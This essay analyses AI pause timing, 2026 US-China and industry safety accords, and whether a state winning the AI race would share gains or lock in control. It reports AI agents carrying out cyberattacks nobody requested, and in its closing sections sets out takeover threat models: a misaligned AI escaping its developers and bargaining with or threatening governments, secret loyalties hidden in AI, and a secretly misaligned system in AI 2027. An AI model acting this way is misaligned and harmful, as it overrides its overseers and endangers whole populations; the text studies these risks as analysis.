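Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, though he told 80,000 Hours that he would have supported the later statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He questioned what people would do with the time. He thought that having six months instead of two could make an enormous difference once AI was automating AI research, but that the same delay would be much less valuable in 2023. He worried that an early voluntary pause would use up willingness to pause that would be needed later.

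A voluntary pause also favors the wrong companies, because the least worried gain ground if only the most worried stop. A country that pauses alone likewise loses influence to those that carry on, especially if it stops training models while others build chip factories and server farms. As its lead shrinks, it has less room for caution.

Shulman thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. Second best might be a race between large international blocs, with the leader far enough ahead to spend an extra six or twelve months on safety and on preventing coups. A close race between companies might be the worst. He much preferred a binding agreement among all the great powers to a voluntary pause, and he supported requiring companies to report on the training of powerful new models.

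Waiting for the critical moment is also risky, since governments can't invent inspection methods and learn to trust them in a few weeks. Tomasik argued that governments are more likely to cooperate if they think about the problem decades ahead, when they would lose little by delaying and still have time to negotiate. This is a good reason to set up the inspections and other arrangements for a pause early, even if Shulman is right that the pause itself should come later.

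### Late 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks it makes sense now because AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. That incident is the kind of evidence Shulman wanted, although, as Amodei noted, it is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody.

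The American and Chinese leaders have drawn different conclusions about the danger of AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November, according to their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel could give both sides shared evidence if they reported their accidents honestly, but it falls far short of inspections or limits on training.

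Within the United States, the September accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls and board oversight as well as audits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These terms fall well short of the government limits Shulman wanted for closely matched companies. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

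In November Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Delays Latest AI Model Training By 6 Weeks*. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thought this slightly underestimated the delay.

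Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. All these delays are much shorter than the one to three years Shulman had in mind.

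Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Shulman's 2024 reasoning partly supports both. A pause is worth more now that AI does a substantial share of AI research, but a country that pauses alone still gives up part of its lead, and China has not agreed to stop.

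## Would a leader that had won share the gains or impose control?

Once a laggard has nothing left to bargain with, its future depends on what the winner wants. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasoned that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and not use it, so he asked separately whether the project would go on to form a singleton. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, he thought an AI was more likely than a human group to do so.

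A singleton need not be a tyranny. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists problems a singleton could solve, including arms races, a wasteful rush to colonise space, and the danger that one state gains decisive technology and uses it to harm everyone else. A singleton could also cause that last harm itself.

### Why the United States held back

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, editor Ben Walker's digest of Bostrom's chapter, gives three reasons why human leaders tend not to seize the world when they have the chance. People dislike betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain another 10 percent. Human groups also split, so if a movement with 60 percent support crushes the other 40 percent, a faction inside the majority may then turn against the rest. Conquest is also expensive, takes lives and loses public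 support.

The test case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack, and carried it out if the threat failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive war, and the mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of one. But it would have required the United States to bomb perhaps 20 Soviet cities.

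In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its nuclear capability to an agency under the United Nations. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters, so that no state could block penalties against itself. Stalin saw that the Western majority could easily outvote him, so the offer to share looked to him like an attempt at control, and the plan collapsed. According to Walker, the plan would have secured American dominance for a generation.

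American restraint is weak evidence of how a state with a decisive advantage would act, because the United States may not have had one. A commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

Advanced AI could also weaken all three reasons for restraint. Shulman and Armstrong expected the leader in an intelligence explosion to secure its monopoly far more easily than the United States could have secured its own. If victory is easy and nearly certain, the risks and burdens of fighting would do little to deter the leader. An army of machines built to be loyal also wouldn't split into factions. The outcome would then depend mainly on the leader's aims and on any institutions that could still restrain it.

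### What Shulman expected of a winner

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong wrote that a winner might enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" on the later steps of AI development. They also wrote that a country with a monopoly on the intelligence explosion might use it to make its own position permanent, with permanent totalitarianism as one possible result. They did not say which outcome was more likely.

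Shulman was fairly hopeful about the long run when he spoke to Patel in 2023. If AI did not take over, he said, "some set of human institutions" would have approved civilisation's path. Since people want different things, he expected considerable diversity to survive. He also said people might keep a varied society nearby and fill distant regions of space with one thing they thought very good, but he called this highly speculative.

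That forecast gives little indication of how a leading state would treat other states, because a set of human institutions could be a world body or one government's ministries. Shulman's remarks about soldiers and police in the same interview are more relevant.

Rulers have always had to recruit their security forces from some part of the population and keep those people on their side, so even an unpopular government needs the support of its armed minority. Democracies are safer when soldiers come from the majority, because they are less likely to shoot at protesters. Shulman pointed out that developers could already change a language model's behaviour very easily. Somebody had reversed GPT-4's progressive leanings on political questionnaires with a little extra training on conservative material. If setting an AI's real motives becomes equally easy, a ruler could choose the loyalties of the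 whole army and would no longer need popular support.

Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a much better-armed United States. Shulman replied that American forces in those wars could destroy any fixed position but could not easily suppress an insurgency within their legal and ethical limits. AI would be especially good at suppressing insurgencies, he said, because it could watch and listen through billions of phones. He was discussing an AI takeover, but he said that human authorities could misuse the same capability.

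These dangers begin inside the leading country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a risk separate from takeover by AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could seize power: by making AI workers loyal to the head of an organisation, by hiding secret loyalties in AI systems, or by keeping the most powerful systems to itself. After such a coup, it would hardly matter whether the country's voters or former government had wanted to share the gains.

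Shulman's proposals from 2024 address the same problem. He told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups when each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. Soldiers who would refuse to join a coup help protect that arrangement, and AI could replace them. He therefore wanted military AI to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Rival factions would jointly audit the systems and approve their aims, preferably by a large supermajority. He also suggested holding elections more often while technology was changing ten or a hundred times faster than usual.

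Shulman hoped that authority over AI, and the means of enforcing it, would reflect several political factions and several countries, so that one faction in one country would be less able to force the rest of the world to go along with it indefinitely. He admitted that this did not look easy. In several Latin American crises, the president opposed the congress, the supreme court was divided, and the army settled the matter by picking a side. Somebody would have to decide in advance how an automated army should judge such a dispute. Foreign governments would also have to secure their say in advance, while the leading power still wanted something from them.

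Neither the 2011 abstract nor these two interviews give a probability that a human leader would share the gains. In 2024 Shulman said that things would more likely than not turn out quite well, with prosperity for everyone, and that there would "probably" be no permanent global totalitarianism. But that forecast also covers outcomes in which no single leader ever wins.

### How long the winner's choice would last

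Subjects of past empires had some hope of outliving them, but AI could remove that hope. In 2023 Shulman, Finnveden and Jess Riedel argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The argument has three steps. First, computers can store a detailed record of an institution's values, or even whole minds that can judge new cases, and can correct copying errors almost perfectly. Second, if people have solved the alignment problem, AI systems can do all the institution's work, so it no longer depends on human officials with aims of their own. Third, an institution with uncontested economic and military power can keep copies of everything it needs in many places and prevent any rival from arising.

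The AI systems' values might still drift as they learned. Finnveden and his co-authors suggested consulting fresh copies with the original values, or letting many systems judge a question separately and taking the majority view. If each copy independently had a 10 percent chance of drifting, a majority of three would go wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of five 0.9 percent. Voting helps much less if the same experience would mislead every copy. A very cautious institution could guard against that by forbidding the kinds of thinking that might change its values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy.

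The same methods would preserve very different aims. *AGI and Lock-in* includes among its examples making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, revering a particular religion, and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. A treaty among the great powers could therefore last as long as a dictatorship. Even a mild arrangement would need some control over everyone, since it would have to watch for people building banned weapons, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

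Finnveden and his co-authors were arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. They acknowledged that almost nobody might want an institution whose aims even its founders could never revise.

Shulman explained to Patel why a free society might still need some permanent rules. If one election in 50 produced a dictatorship that could never be removed, democracy would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 elections and a 13 percent chance of surviving 100. To stay free for a very long time, a society has to rule out the few changes it could not undo.

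He thought the speed of an intelligence explosion might help with this. If minds run a thousand times faster than ours, a war that breaks out once in a thousand years of their time breaks out every year of ours. People usually neglect dangers centuries away, but they would have strong reasons to sign a lasting treaty against a danger they expected within the year.

Dictators' aims could grow more extreme before they became fixed. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the system was terrible in many ways, rose to the top and then would not use violence to hold it together. A party that used AI to maximise its members' loyalty would be unlikely to promote another Gorbachev. Its leaders might use the same tools on themselves and come to believe their own propaganda.

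### What sharing would cost the leader

A leader could make everyone else much richer and still keep most of the gains. In an invented example, AI raises world output from 100 to 10,000. The leader, which started with 25, now controls all of it but gives the others 20 percent. Their output rises from 75 to 2,000, and the leader keeps 8,000, 320 times what it started with.

How much the leader loses by making that gift depends on how much it values extra wealth. Some leaders might value each doubling equally, so that going from 5,000 to 10,000 is worth no more than going from 25 to 50. Others might value every extra unit equally, however much they already had.

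| Share given away | Others' output | Leader keeps | Part of its gain lost, if it values each doubling equally | Part of its gain lost, if it values each unit equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 12% | 50% |

The percentages also show when sharing is worthwhile as insurance. Suppose that keeping everything would provoke resistance that might put the leader back where it started, and that giving away 20 percent would prevent that resistance. A leader that values doublings should share if the chance of being put back is above 4 percent, while one that values units should share only if it is above 20 percent.

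This reasoning fails for a leader that cares about rank, since it would rather have all of world output than four-fifths of it. It also fails for a leader that fears the others, because 2,000 is 20 times the old world economy and would pay for many weapons. Such a leader might give away medicines and consumer goods but keep the chips and robot factories. Everyone else would be rich but unable to stop the leader from changing its mind.

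Even a leader that wants all available resources might not need to give away much. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that sunlight reaching the Earth could supply about a million watts per person, enough to run AI equal to 50,000 human brains for each person. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat. A leader could take everything beyond the Earth and leave the planet to the others, giving up only about one part in two billion of these resources. Shulman used these figures to show how rich a future society could be, so the conclusion about sharing is an inference from them. His most direct remark about the burden of generosity was "It wouldn't be that costly," which he said in the Patel interview about a rogue AI promising to spare humanity or reward those who helped it.

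A leader willing to share would also have to choose a form of sharing that lasts. Shulman pointed out that if a tax on natural resources funded an equal income for every mind, people could create more AIs to collect the income until each payment barely covered the cost of running one. He suggested that a society could require anyone who creates a new mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. It could also divide the resources first and let families or jurisdictions decide how many minds to support with their own share.

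In the same guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing usually begins much earlier, through trade. The inventors of a technology tend to sell or lease it because it is worth more when more people use it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought a jump that large was unlikely. The argument is stronger for companies than for large countries, which start with a sizeable share of the world economy and so need a much smaller jump.

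A leading country might end up with nearly everything without deciding to take it. Davidson argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that a leader could dominate world output without conquest, either because its growth speeds up as its economy gets larger or because it claims resources in space first. Suppose one country produces 60 and the others together produce 40, and an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. When the leader's output reaches 6,000, the others produce about 118, and the leader's share has risen from 60 to 98 percent. The others are almost three times richer than before, but they depend entirely on the leader's goodwill. If technology and investment flow freely across borders, the others grow faster and the gap opens more slowly, so in this case how much the leader shares depends largely on its trade policy.

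### Offers from a rogue AI

Laggards that expect to end up in this position might accept help from almost anyone. Shulman described to Patel how a misaligned AI could exploit that. After escaping its developers' control, it would approach governments that were behind in AI or internationally isolated and offer them advanced technology in return for robots, server farms and protection. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check. The AI could also tell them that the leading powers would pull further ahead if they refused, or that another country would take the deal. It could also threaten whole countries and individual leaders.

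Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman said one might hope they would refuse, but that the AI would have many arguments and could be a better negotiator than any human politician. A government facing destruction might also risk a broken promise rather than accept certain defeat.

Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. The Spaniards had better weapons, but the Aztecs could have overwhelmed them by numbers alone. The Spaniards won by forming the core of a coalition of local groups that resented Aztec rule and supplied the vast majority of the troops. Afterwards the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too.

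Several readers of Grace's guide had already argued over this example. One noted that European diseases killed many of the defenders, which makes the conquest a less exact model of winning through technology and diplomacy. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the local allies strengthened the comparison with AI. He wrote that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

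The Aztecs' enemies could not make the Spaniards keep their promises once the empire had fallen. A laggard that helped a rogue AI would have the same problem, and one that trusted a human leader's promise to share would be in much the same position after the leader had won. But the risk that laggards will help a rogue AI gives a human leader a selfish reason to share early, because governments that already have a secure stake in the outcome are less likely to listen to the AI's offer.

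Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 with two endings. In the more hopeful one, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty, and the two countries build a new AI to enforce it. But the Chinese system is secretly misaligned and takes for itself the part of space that China believes it has won. On the American side, a small committee keeps control of the most powerful AI, although ordinary people become very rich. In the other ending, both countries' systems are misaligned, and a similar treaty only keeps humans calm until the AIs no longer need them.
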